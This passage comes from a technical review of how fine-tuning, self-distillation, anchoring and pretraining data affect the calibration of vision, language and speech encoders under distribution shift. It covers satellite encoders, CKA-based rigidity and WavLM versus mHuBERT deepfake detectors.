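The comparison between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP is the closest of these studies to a test of freezing against fine-tuning, but CLIP learned from captions, and its zero-shot head comes from text instead of labelled images. None of the studies compares calibration under shift between frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of the same self-supervised encoder, with a linear probe on the frozen one. Kumar and colleagues had suitable pairs of models, including some pretrained with the contrastive method MoCo-v2, but compared their accuracy rather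 than their calibration. The RTE comparison covers fine-tuned versions of a self-supervised encoder, but it used only clean data and did not include a version with only a linear probe. Lehmann and colleagues measured calibration under shift only in frozen encoders. It is therefore unclear how much of CLIP's deterioration would also occur in an encoder such as MAE or HuBERT.

### A bound on calibration error under shift

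Oh and colleagues also looked for properties of clean data that might limit calibration error under shift. For a two-class model $h$ with $d$ features, they derived the bound

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{clean}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling term}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared difference between the model's probability and that of an ideal calibrated predictor. The clean error comes from a finite sample, and the sampling term shrinks as that sample grows. $\Delta$ is the smallest total error on clean and shifted data that any single model of the allowed kind could achieve. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix on clean data, with each feature rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

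A small $\sigma_{\min}$ means that some features are nearly redundant. For two features with correlation 0.99, for example, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.01. Redundancy is risky because very different heads can behave alike on clean data but differently after a shift. If two features are almost identical on clean inputs, a head with weights 5 and −4 gives nearly the same logits as one with weights 0.5 and 0.5. If a shift then makes the features independent, the standard deviation of the first head's logits rises from about 1 to 6.4, while that of the second falls to 0.7. The first head becomes far more confident even though each feature has the same distribution as before.

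The bound rests on strong assumptions:

- Each feature has the same distribution on clean and shifted data, so only the relationships between features can change. This excludes the shifts in the earlier one-feature model, such as haze that brings the class means closer together.
- Every pair of features follows a joint normal distribution.
- The model's probability is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. An ordinary linear head applies a sigmoid or softmax to a weighted sum of many features, which doesn't have this form.

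The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything. The rescaled covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its singular values average 1 and the smallest can't exceed 1. The term $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is therefore at least $d$, the number of features, whereas a squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The theorem points to quantities that may be worth improving, but experiments are needed to test whether improving them helps.

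Oh and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 1,000 normally distributed features. Across 111 small networks, the sum of clean ECE and the singular-value term correlated strongly with ECE under shift. A penalty intended to raise the smallest singular value reduced the shifted ECE of the best models from 0.248 to 0.178. Self-distillation, the student-and-teacher training that DINO also uses, reduced it to 0.172, and combining the two reduced it to 0.160.

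### Learning from a slowly changing teacher

Their method for CLIP, CaRot, combines the same two ideas. It fine-tunes the image and text encoders with CLIP's original contrastive objective, matching each training image to a description of its class. It adds the penalty $\|W_v^{\top}W_v - I\|^2$, where $W_v$ is the last layer of the image encoder and $I$ is the identity matrix, to encourage the layer to keep its output directions distinct. The third loss term is self-distillation with a running-average teacher like DINO's, which trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct pairings. Because those probabilities differ between images, training pushes the model less toward being equally certain about all of them.

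With the ViT-B/16, CaRot reached 62.6 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.079 under shift, compared with an ECE of 0.091 for the best competing fine-tuning method. CaRot also led on ImageNet images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, though its gains were smaller for fine-grained changes such as JPEG compression. It roughly restored the calibration that the two ViTs had lost in ordinary fine-tuning, and the ViT-L/14 had an ECE of 0.074 under shift. It restored only part of the lost calibration in the ResNet-50, which had an ECE of 0.171, compared with 0.096 for the zero-shot model.

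Almost all of the improvement came from self-distillation. With the contrastive objective alone, the ViT-B/16 had a shifted ECE of 0.184. The singular-value penalty lowered it to 0.180 and self-distillation to 0.077. Using both gave 0.079, so adding the penalty to self-distillation didn't improve calibration under shift, though it did lower the clean ECE from 0.052 to 0.047. CaRot's success is therefore weak evidence for the singular-value part of the theory.

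Its results don't fully fit the other part either. Doubling the weight on self-distillation from 1 to 2 reduced the shifted ECE from 0.100 to 0.078 but raised the clean ECE from 0.039 to 0.063. Stronger self-distillation may make the model underconfident on clean images, as label smoothing can, and so hide some of its overconfidence under shift.

### Keeping uncertainty from early training

Xie and colleagues also use a model's own predictions to guide training, but they take them from one early point. They first train with ordinary cross-entropy until an epoch chosen on validation data, then save a frozen copy of the model, which they call the anchor. In the main training run, two extra loss terms discourage the model from becoming much more certain than the anchor.

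The first term compares the model's probabilities with the anchor's. The second uses the anchor's features. For each class, Xie and colleagues average the features of the training examples, giving more weight to examples whose true class has a high probability under the anchor. They then turn each example's similarity to these class averages into a second set of probabilities. An example halfway between two class averages gets an uncertain target from this step, even if the anchor's head assigns one class a fairly high probability.

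If $p^{a}$ denotes the anchor's probabilities, $q$ those based on similarity, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the weights on the two terms, the loss for one example is lowest when the model predicts

$$p = \frac{t + \alpha p^{a} + \beta q}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, an example's target is 0.89 if both sources give the true class a probability of 0.6, and 0.997 if both give it 0.99. This method lowers the target mostly for difficult examples, whereas label smoothing lowers it equally for all of them. Unlike plain cross-entropy, this method also gives the logits a finite optimum.

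On clean CIFAR-100 images, the method reduced the fully fine-tuned ViT's ECE from 0.096 to 0.009 and barely changed its accuracy. Xie and colleagues also tested the method under distribution shift, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR and a Llama3-8B model adapted with LoRA. On corrupted CIFAR images, the anchored ResNet-50 had a lower ECE than most of the alternatives at every severity. The Llama model was trained on the easier questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, and then tested on ARC's harder questions and two other question sets.

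| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning: ECE | With anchor: accuracy | With anchor: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier (clean) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 92.7% | 0.017 |
| ARC, harder | 79.8% | 0.183 | 77.6% | 0.093 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 92.2% | 0.025 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | 73.1% | 0.125 |

The anchor appears to make confidence more responsive to question difficulty, as well as lowering it overall. Assuming all of the ECE was overconfidence, the ordinary model's mean confidence fell by only about 1 percentage point from the easier to the harder ARC questions, while its accuracy fell by 13. With the anchor, confidence fell by about 8 points and accuracy by 15, so accuracy still fell about twice as much as confidence.

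The choice of anchor affects calibration. On the harder ARC questions, when the model had also trained on similar questions, an early anchor gave an ECE of 0.036 and a late one 0.097. For Llama on both parts of ARC, the best anchor was the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. This resembles the CLIP result, in which the zero-shot model was better calibrated under shift than its fine-tuned versions. Llama and CLIP can make useful predictions before adaptation, but a self-supervised image or speech encoder with a new head can't, so its anchor has to come from a short period of training on the task. For the ViT, Xie and colleagues used the model from epoch 5.

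### Penalizing confidence away from the training data

Self-distillation and anchoring act on the training examples, so they influence predictions on other inputs only indirectly. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* proposes a more direct approach. A Bayesian prior specifies which weights are plausible before training on the labels. The paper's prior favours weights that make the model uncertain on inputs that differ meaningfully from the training data. Fine-tuning then learns an approximate distribution over weights that balances this preference against fitting the labelled examples.

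In the small network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the ordinary loss places no limit on the logits when $x_2$ is far from zero, because no training example varies in that direction. A prior that included such inputs would favour smaller logits there, which could correct the overconfident model but could also make the underconfident one worse.

The paper reports significant improvements in calibration, selective prediction and detection of inputs from new classes, on image and text classification tasks. Better detection of new classes is weak evidence of better calibration on blurred or noisy images of known classes, where high uncertainty is not always appropriate.

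## How encoder representations move under corruption

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that satellite-pretrained encoders become so overconfident because their features change too little under corruption for the head to lower its confidence. All of their evidence comes from frozen encoders.

### Sixteen encoders on corrupted satellite images

Eight of the sixteen encoders tested learned from satellite or aerial imagery. Six of these learned by predicting masked parts of the input, while Panopticon and a satellite version of DINOv3 used self-distillation. Seven more learned from natural images, six of them with labels. The sixteenth is the baseline, which has random, untrained filters.

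The four classification datasets, ADVANCE, m-EuroSAT, RESISC45 and So2Sat, have between 10 and 45 classes and between 2,600 and 24,800 training images. Lehmann and colleagues trained every linear probe only on clean images, then tested it under cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at all five grades.

On clean images, the satellite and natural-image encoders had almost equal accuracy (0.847 and 0.839, respectively) and almost equal ECE. Under corruption, the satellite encoders had higher average ECE in all 15 conditions.

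| Corruption | Pretraining images | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Satellite | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Cloud | Natural | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | Satellite | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise | Natural | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | Satellite | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
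| Motion blur | Natural | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Nearly all of this error is overconfidence. If both groups' accuracy at cloud grade 3 was close to the overall average of 0.34, mean confidence was roughly 0.74 for the satellite encoders and 0.58 for the natural-image encoders. The natural-image encoders had lowered their confidence much more than the satellite encoders.

The choice of input bands doesn't explain the gap. m-EuroSAT and So2Sat include bands beyond the usual three colours, and each encoder used whichever bands gave it the best accuracy. On the other two datasets, where every encoder received the same colour images, the satellite group still had the higher ECE in 14 of the 15 conditions and tied in the other, the mildest noise.

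A similar gap appeared in segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. Lehmann and colleagues put a small decoder on each frozen encoder and tested it on five more datasets. Between clean images and grade 5 blur, per-pixel ECE grew by an average factor of 4.75 for the satellite encoders and 3.47 for the natural-image ones. Under sensor noise, the factors were 8.30 and 7.34, with wide variation within each group. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in both groups.

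### Clean rankings say little about shifted ones

Lehmann and colleagues checked whether low clean ECE is a good guide to choosing an encoder that holds up under cloud. They compared the encoders' rankings with and without cloud using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of encoder pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Sixteen encoders form 120 pairs, so a $\tau$ of zero means that about 60 pairs kept their order, as expected by chance.

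| First ranking | Second ranking | $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy, cloud grade 3 | 0.39 | about 83 |
| Clean ECE | ECE, cloud grade 3 | 0.07 | about 64 |
| Clean ECE | ECE, cloud grade 5 | 0.04 | about 62 |
| ECE, cloud grade 3 | ECE, cloud grade 5 | 0.72 | about 103 |

Sampling noise probably explains part of the poor agreement, since clean ECE ranged only from 0.020 to 0.064 across the encoders, but that doesn't make clean ECE any more useful for choosing an encoder. The ranking under moderate cloud predicts the ranking under severe cloud much better, so an engineer would learn more from testing on a simulated corruption than from a longer test on clean images.

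Clean accuracy isn't a dependable guide either. Under sensor noise, the clean accuracy ranking had almost no relation to the accuracy ranking at grade 3 ($\tau = 0.05$). Having few labels also changes the calibration ranking. When Lehmann and colleagues trained the probes on 1 percent of the data instead of 75 percent, the accuracy ranking stayed largely the same ($\tau = 0.75$) but the ECE ranking did not ($\tau = 0.28$).

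Swin-Tiny, a natural-image encoder trained with labels, had the highest clean ECE of all 16 encoders, at 0.064, and the lowest at cloud grade 3, at 0.09. Temperature scaling on clean data raised its ECE at that grade by 0.069, so it may have started out underconfident, like some of the ImageNet models that Hekler and colleagues tested. But initial underconfidence doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because their average ECEs at cloud grade 3 were still 0.403 and 0.251 after temperature scaling.

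### Measuring how features move

To find out why the groups differ, Lehmann and colleagues compared each encoder's features for the same images before and after corruption. Their main measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ hold the features of the clean images, with one row per image, and let $Y$ hold the features of the corrupted versions in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

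$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is high when images that had similar features before the corruption still have similar features afterwards. Lehmann and colleagues applied a correction for small samples, because uncorrected CKA can be high even for unrelated features when there are many features and few images.

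Representational rigidity means that the features keep their arrangement relative to one another under corruption, which shows up as a high CKA. The individual feature vectors can still move, because rotating all of them, scaling them all by the same factor or adding the same vector to each leaves CKA at exactly 1. Lehmann and colleagues therefore also measured per-sample drift, the distance $\|x^{\text{corr}} - x^{\text{clean}}\|$ between an image's features before and after corruption.

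Their third measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions the features effectively use. If $\lambda_k$ is the amount of variation along the $k$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Three directions with equal variation give a ratio of 3. If their variations are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

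### From rigid features to confident errors

Corruption changed the satellite encoders' representations less. At the layer that feeds the head, CKA between clean and corrupted images averaged about 0.82, compared with about 0.61 for the natural-image encoders. The satellite encoders also had a much lower participation ratio on clean images, about 13 compared with 31. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that satellite pretraining favors features that resist changes to the input, which would concentrate the variation in a few stable directions.

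Every encoder's representations moved under corruption. From grade 1 to grade 5, average CKA fell from 0.93 to 0.71 in the satellite group and from 0.83 to 0.40 in the natural-image group.

To test the next step in the proposed chain, Lehmann and colleagues calculated, for each corruption, the rank correlation between an image's drift and the model's confidence in its prediction. A strongly negative value would mean the model was less confident on images whose features had moved further. The correlation averaged −0.17 for the natural-image encoders and −0.07 for the satellite encoders.

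About 14 percent of test images for the satellite encoders, and 6 percent for the natural-image ones, combined above-median drift, confidence above 0.9 and a wrong prediction. The satellite encoders can move less overall and still make more of these errors because drift is compared with a median, so half of the images count as strongly displaced however small the movement is.

The hypothesis is that satellite pretraining makes features rigid, which keeps the logits nearly constant, so the head stays confident when its predictions are wrong. The group differences in CKA, in the correlation between drift and confidence, and in confident errors support this hypothesis (all p < 0.015), but they come from one set of 15 encoders and a single random seed. The untrained baseline is missing because its two layers don't allow a comparable layer-by-layer analysis.

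### How well the chain holds up

If rigidity causes overconfidence, more rigid encoders should lose more calibration. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 15 encoders by CKA and by the increase in ECE in each of the 15 conditions. The two rankings were positively correlated in every condition, with a median correlation of 0.39, but the p-value was below 0.05 in only six. The smallest p-value was 0.017, which would not be significant after a standard correction for 15 tests. The correlations are also not independent, because the same encoders appear in every condition, so 15 positive results are weaker evidence than they seem.

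The correlation could also come entirely from the difference between the groups. If every satellite encoder ranked above every natural-image encoder on both measures, but the two measures were unrelated within each group, the expected correlation across all 15 encoders would be 0.75. The real groups overlap, but a median of 0.39 could still arise even if rigidity had no effect within either group. Any other difference between the groups that raised both CKA and ECE would produce the same pattern.

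The natural-image group includes convolutional networks as well as transformers, and the groups also differ in size and training recipe. Pretraining on natural images often includes blur and colour changes, whereas the satellite encoders that reconstruct masked inputs were trained mostly with cropping, flipping and masking. A natural-image encoder may therefore be more robust to blur. Lehmann and colleagues could rule out the possibility that the gap arises because satellite training sets often exclude cloudy images, since it is just as clear under blur and noise.

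The link between drift and confidence is weak in both groups. At a rank correlation of −0.17, drift accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in confidence ranks. The correlation compares images within one condition, so it doesn't measure how far average confidence fell between clean and corrupted images. A model's confidence could fall by the same amount on every corrupted image and the correlation could still be zero.

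Low dimensionality and high CKA aren't fully independent evidence. Suppose an encoder's clean variation is spread evenly over $p$ of its $D$ feature dimensions, and a corruption adds random noise with $s$ times as much total variation, spread over all $D$. With enough images,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + p\,s(s+2)/D}}$$

For $D = 1{,}000$ and $s = 5$, CKA is 0.83 when $p$ is 13 and 0.69 when $p$ is 31, even though the noise is equally large. Some of the measured difference in rigidity could therefore come from the difference in participation ratio.

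Low dimensionality could also cause overconfidence without rigidity. If the head needs large weights on directions in which clean features vary little, corruption that adds variation in those directions would enlarge the logits. Redundant features pose the same danger in Oh and colleagues' bound.

The untrained baseline is another problem for an explanation based on pretraining. Its ECE was 0.65 at cloud grade 3, higher than that of any pretrained encoder, and reached 0.92 under sensor noise. Its filters had never learned to ignore anything, so something else made it overconfident, and that might also contribute to overconfidence in the satellite encoders.

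Panopticon is the clearest exception among the pretrained encoders. Its CKA was 0.79, close to the satellite average, but only about 3 percent of its predictions were confident errors on strongly displaced images, the lowest share of any encoder analyzed. Its ECE was close to the natural-image average under all three corruptions at grade 3. But its per-pixel ECE in segmentation grew 5.31-fold under blur, one of the largest increases, so its advantage may not extend beyond classification.

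Lehmann and colleagues suggest that Panopticon's training on many sensors may explain the exception. In *Panopticon*, Waldmann, Shah and colleagues (2025) give the student and teacher networks images of the same place from different satellites, often taken at different times. This encourages the encoder to ignore differences between sensors while keeping information about the place.

Waldmann and colleagues initialized Panopticon with the weights of DINOv2, which was trained on natural images. Panopticon also has one of the highest participation ratios in the satellite group. Its good calibration could therefore come from its sensor training, its natural-image initialization or its higher-dimensional features, and a single encoder isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

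### When rigidity is harmless

If a corruption left every feature vector unchanged, predictions and confidences would stay the same, and so would accuracy and calibration. For the model to become overconfident, the features must move enough to change predictions, but not in a way that lowers confidence. This can happen even when CKA is high.

A hypothetical encoder has two independent features. The first reflects scene brightness, has a variance of 100 and carries no information about the class. The second has a variance of 5 and separates two classes well enough that a head using only this feature is 97.7 percent accurate and perfectly calibrated. Scrambling a feature here means randomly shuffling its values across images.

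| What the corruption does | CKA | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambles the brightness feature | 0.002 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Scrambles the class feature | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.977 |
| Sets the class feature to zero | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The corruption that lowers centered kernel alignment (CKA) the most doesn't change the model's predictions, because the head doesn't use the feature that changed. The other two corruptions remove all information about the class but leave CKA close to 1. One makes the model badly overconfident, while the other leaves it calibrated because it sets the class feature to zero, and the head then gives both classes a probability of 0.5.

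CKA is insensitive here because high-variance directions dominate it. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that the effect of disturbing one direction grows with the square of its variance. Disturbing a direction with ten times the variance of another therefore changes CKA a hundred times as much, whether or not the head uses that direction.

CKA shows the same weakness on real encoders. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of the text encoder BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT pretrained from different random weights. The change measured by CKA passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97 percent of the components,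 when the accuracy of a linear probe on a two-class sentiment task had already fallen from 80 to 63 percent. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports an average threshold of 99 percent for CKA in a similar test on an image classifier.

CKA is also unaffected by any displacement that all images share because, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes, centring the features removes it. If haze shifted every feature vector by the same amount, CKA would stay at 1, but the shift could move many images across the decision boundary. Per-sample drift measures this movement but doesn't show whether it changes the logits.

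This ambiguity leads researchers to interpret the same CKA value in opposite ways. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) uses CKA to measure how robust frozen encoders are to scanner artifacts, and takes a value near 1 as evidence of robustness. Lehmann and colleagues treat a high value as a warning sign. Either reading can be right, depending on whether class information survives the corruption.

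Research on uncertainty describes the harmful case as feature collapse. An encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region as familiar ones, which, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains, leads to overconfident predictions. A common remedy, described in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), limits how much the encoder $f$ may shrink or stretch distances between inputs:

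$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \le d_F\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr) \le K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2)$$

$d_I$ is the distance between two inputs, $d_F$ is the distance between their features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps small input changes from causing large feature changes. But the distance between a clean input and its corrupted version only roughly indicates how much evidence the corruption removed. A small cloud over an empty field may change the same number of pixels as one over the only runway, but only the second hides the airport. Ideally, only the cloud over the runway would change the features.

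Lehmann and colleagues applied the clean-trained probe to the corrupted features, so their results don't show how much class information survived in each encoder. Low accuracy could mean either that the information was gone or that it had moved to where the probe couldn't use it. Training a second probe on corrupted features would distinguish the two. High accuracy from the second probe would show that the information had survived in a form that the first probe couldn't use.

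### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would be to pretrain the same architecture with the same objective on satellite images and on natural images, using the same number of images, the same augmentations and several random seeds for each. If the calibration gap disappeared, differences in architecture, labels or augmentation had probably caused it. To isolate the effect of augmentation, researchers could repeat both runs with and without blur and colour changes.

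A first version would take fewer resources if it used existing encoders. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar, 2026) compares five pairs of satellite and general-purpose encoders with matching objectives and architectures, including DINO with SatDINO and two versions of DINOv3. The comparison covers only accuracy on clean images, with every encoder frozen. On most datasets, satellite pretraining improved accuracy in three of the pairs and reduced it in two.

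Their results show why one pair wouldn't be enough. SatMAE and Scale-MAE are masked autoencoders trained on the same satellite images, but with a linear probe, SatMAE was less accurate than the ordinary MAE on all five datasets, while Scale-MAE was more accurate on four. How features are extracted can also matter. On one dataset, averaging the satellite DINOv3's features over all image patches, instead of using its single summary vector, raised linear-probe accuracy from 72.7 to 84.9 percent.

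The pairs should also have similar clean accuracy, because a less accurate model has a different calibration problem to begin with. Agrawal and colleagues found that the satellite version of the large DINOv3 model trailed the web version by up to 22.5 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter versions are a closer match. Siméoni and colleagues report average scores of 81.1 and 81.6 on six satellite classification tasks. As a control, the researchers could add an untrained copy of the same architecture, as *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) does for the large DINOv3 model.

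Matched pairs would isolate the effect of the pretraining images, but testing the effect of rigidity requires changing rigidity directly. Researchers could continue pretraining copies of one encoder on clean and corrupted versions of the same images, with a penalty on the distance between the two versions' features that differs in strength from copy to copy. For each copy, they would then train a head on clean images and measure its signed calibration gap under corruption, along with the accuracy of a second probe trained on corrupted features.

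If rigidity causes overconfidence, the gap should grow with the penalty among copies that retain the same amount of class information. If the gap depends only on how much class information survives, copies whose second probes are equally accurate should have similar gaps, however rigid they are. Repeating the test after full fine-tuning would show whether the effect persists when the encoder's weights can change.

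## Speech deepfake detectors built on WavLM and multilingual HuBERT

Lehmann and colleagues compared frozen image encoders. Kulkarni and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with fully fine-tuned speech encoders. They argue that detectors built on WavLM become overconfident on altered recordings, while detectors built on mHuBERT, a multilingual version of HuBERT, remain stable. They didn't report expected calibration error (ECE) or any other direct comparison of confidence with accuracy, but they did report equal error rate (EER) and mean predictive entropy, which together limit how overconfident each detector could have been.

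### Six encoders in one detector

Most of the best published speech deepfake detectors use an encoder with about 300 million parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues wanted to know whether encoders a third of that size could compete, and how much their pretraining mattered. They designed a detector called RAPTOR and trained it six times, changing only the encoder.

| Encoder | Parameters | Pretraining data |
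|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-Base | 95 million | 960 hours of English audiobooks |
| mHuBERT-Iter1 | 95 million | 90,000 hours in 147 languages, first round |
| mHuBERT-Iter2 | 95 million | Same data, second round |
| mHuBERT-Final | 95 million | Same data, final round |
| WavLM-Base | 94 million | The same 960 hours as HuBERT-Base |
| WavLM-Base+ | 94 million | 60,000 hours plus two further speech collections |

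RAPTOR uses the features from all of an encoder's layers, since the traces of speech synthesis may be clearer in some layers than in others. It groups neighbouring layers into pairs. For pair $p$ at time $t$, a small gate produces two weights, $\alpha_{p,1}(t)$ and $\alpha_{p,2}(t)$, that sum to one, and the detector mixes the two layers' features $h$ accordingly:

$$\tilde{h}_p(t) = \alpha_{p,1}(t)\,h_{2p-1}(t) + \alpha_{p,2}(t)\,h_{2p}(t)$$

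A second set of gates combines the pairs. The detector then pools the result over time and converts it into a probability that the speech is fake. During training, each recording passes through the detector once in its original form and once distorted, and an extra loss term penalizes differences between the gate weights in the two passes. This encourages the detector to rely on the same layers when the sound changes, but doesn't directly limit its confidence.

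For the main comparison, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the detectors on nine datasets augmented with noise, music, background speech and reverberation, updating all of the encoder's weights. They tested on 14 datasets, at least five of which come from the same collections as the training data. The two families performed similarly on unaltered recordings. Average EER was 7.8 percent for mHuBERT-Iter2, 9.0 for mHuBERT-Final, 9.3 for WavLM-Base+, and between 9.1 and 10.5 for the other three.

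### Three altered copies of each recording

To see how confidently the detectors failed, Kulkarni and colleagues made three altered copies of each test recording. One simulates an internet phone call, another has added noise, and the last has a changed speed and pitch. They averaged the detector's three fake-speech probabilities, calculated the EER of these averages, and subtracted the EER on the original recordings. They also calculated the entropy of each copy's prediction and averaged it over the copies:

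$$U(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} H\bigl(p^{(k)}(x)\bigr)$$

where $p^{(k)}(x)$ is the probability of fake speech for copy $k$ of recording $x$.

They did this on three of the test sets. In-the-Wild contains recordings of celebrities and politicians found online, ASVspoof 2019 comes from a detection challenge, and FoR is another collection of genuine and synthetic speech. The table gives the change in EER in percentage points and the mean of $U$ over each test set. The last two rows show larger detectors that Kulkarni and colleagues trained for comparison, using the XLS-R encoder and different classifiers.

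| Detector | In-the-Wild: EER change | In-the-Wild: entropy | ASVspoof 2019: EER change | ASVspoof 2019: entropy | FoR: EER change | FoR: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-Base | +0.99 | 0.384 | +0.48 | 0.289 | +42.51 | 0.418 |
| mHuBERT-Iter1 | +0.89 | 0.367 | +0.40 | 0.354 | +42.95 | 0.405 |
| mHuBERT-Iter2 | +0.38 | 0.321 | +1.66 | 0.277 | +45.72 | 0.321 |
| mHuBERT-Final | +0.38 | 0.358 | −0.18 | 0.252 | +46.02 | 0.391 |
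| WavLM-Base | +13.88 | 0.274 | +16.57 | 0.190 | +44.13 | 0.265 |
| WavLM-Base+ | +13.14 | 0.214 | +9.82 | 0.141 | +44.74 | 0.168 |
| XLS-R with AASIST | +1.83 | 0.227 | +1.57 | 0.124 | +45.03 | 0.263 |
| XLS-R with TCM | +1.70 | 0.299 | +1.06 | 0.214 | +44.79 | 0.247 |

On In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 2019, the alterations raised EER by 10 to 17 points for the WavLM detectors and by less than 2 points for every other detector. The WavLM detectors also had low entropy, and Kulkarni and colleagues interpret this combination as overconfidence. They warn that such a detector wouldn't show enough uncertainty to trigger a human review. They consider mHuBERT's higher entropy and small rise in EER consistent with good calibration.

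The WavLM detectors stand out for how many more errors they made, not for their low entropy. The XLS-R detector with AASIST had lower entropy than WavLM-Base on both datasets, and the lowest of all on ASVspoof 2019, but the alterations barely affected its EER.

Kulkarni and colleagues also interpret $U$ as a measure of how sensitive an encoder's features are to alterations, but $U$ can be low even when a detector reverses its decision between copies of a recording. Suppose the detector gives one copy a 0.99 probability of being fake and another 0.01. The average entropy of the two predictions is only 0.06, because each is confident. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. The difference between these two entropies would measure disagreement between copies, but the study doesn't report it. It also doesn't report entropy on the original recordings, so it is unclear whether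 the alterations made the WavLM detectors more or less confident.

### What mean entropy reveals about confidence

Mean entropy doesn't determine mean confidence exactly, but it does restrict it to a range. With natural logarithms, the entropy $H(c)$ of a two-class prediction falls from $\ln 2$, about 0.693, at a confidence $c$ of 0.5 to zero at a confidence of 1. The curve bulges upwards between these points, so it never falls below the straight line that connects them:

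$$H(c) \ge 2\ln 2\,(1-c)$$

Let $\bar{c}$ be the mean confidence and $U$ the mean entropy over all predictions. Averaging both sides and rearranging gives a lower limit:

$$\bar{c} \ge 1 - \frac{U}{2\ln 2}$$

The upper limit comes from Jensen's inequality. For a curve with this shape, the average of the entropies can't exceed the entropy of the average confidence:

$$H(\bar{c}) \ge U$$

Since entropy falls as confidence rises, $\bar{c}$ can't exceed the confidence at which $H$ equals $U$.

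WavLM-Base+ had a mean entropy of 0.214 on the altered In-the-Wild recordings, so its mean confidence was between 0.846 and 0.945. The mean would be 0.945 if every prediction had the same confidence, and 0.846 if about 31 percent of predictions had a confidence of 0.5 and the rest had a confidence of 1.

The EER provides an estimate of accuracy to compare with this range. At the EER threshold, a detector misclassifies the same share of genuine and fake recordings, so its accuracy is one minus the EER, whatever the mix of the two classes. The alterations raised WavLM-Base+'s EER on the In-the-Wild recordings from 2.24 to 15.38 percent, so its estimated accuracy on the altered recordings is 0.846. The same calculation for all six encoders gives the following accuracies and ranges of mean confidence.

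| Encoder | In-the-Wild: accuracy | In-the-Wild: confidence | ASVspoof 2019: accuracy | ASVspoof 2019: confidence | FoR: accuracy | FoR: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-Base | 0.957 | 0.723–0.871 | 0.957 | 0.792–0.916 | 0.512 | 0.698–0.853 |
| mHuBERT-Iter1 | 0.969 | 0.735–0.880 | 0.942 | 0.745–0.886 | 0.511 | 0.708–0.860 |
| mHuBERT-Iter2 | 0.981 | 0.768–0.902 | 0.956 | 0.800–0.921 | 0.511 | 0.768–0.902 |
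| mHuBERT-Final | 0.980 | 0.742–0.884 | 0.970 | 0.818–0.931 | 0.511 | 0.718–0.868 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.836 | 0.802–0.922 | 0.792 | 0.863–0.953 | 0.511 | 0.809–0.926 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.846 | 0.846–0.945 | 0.873 | 0.898–0.968 | 0.507 | 0.879–0.960 |

### Testing the claim

On In-the-Wild, WavLM may be overconfident, but the ranges don't prove it. The signed calibration gap for WavLM-Base+ is between zero and +0.10. It would be zero only if every prediction were either completely uncertain or completely certain, so some overconfidence is likely. For WavLM-Base, the gap could be anywhere from −0.03 to +0.09.

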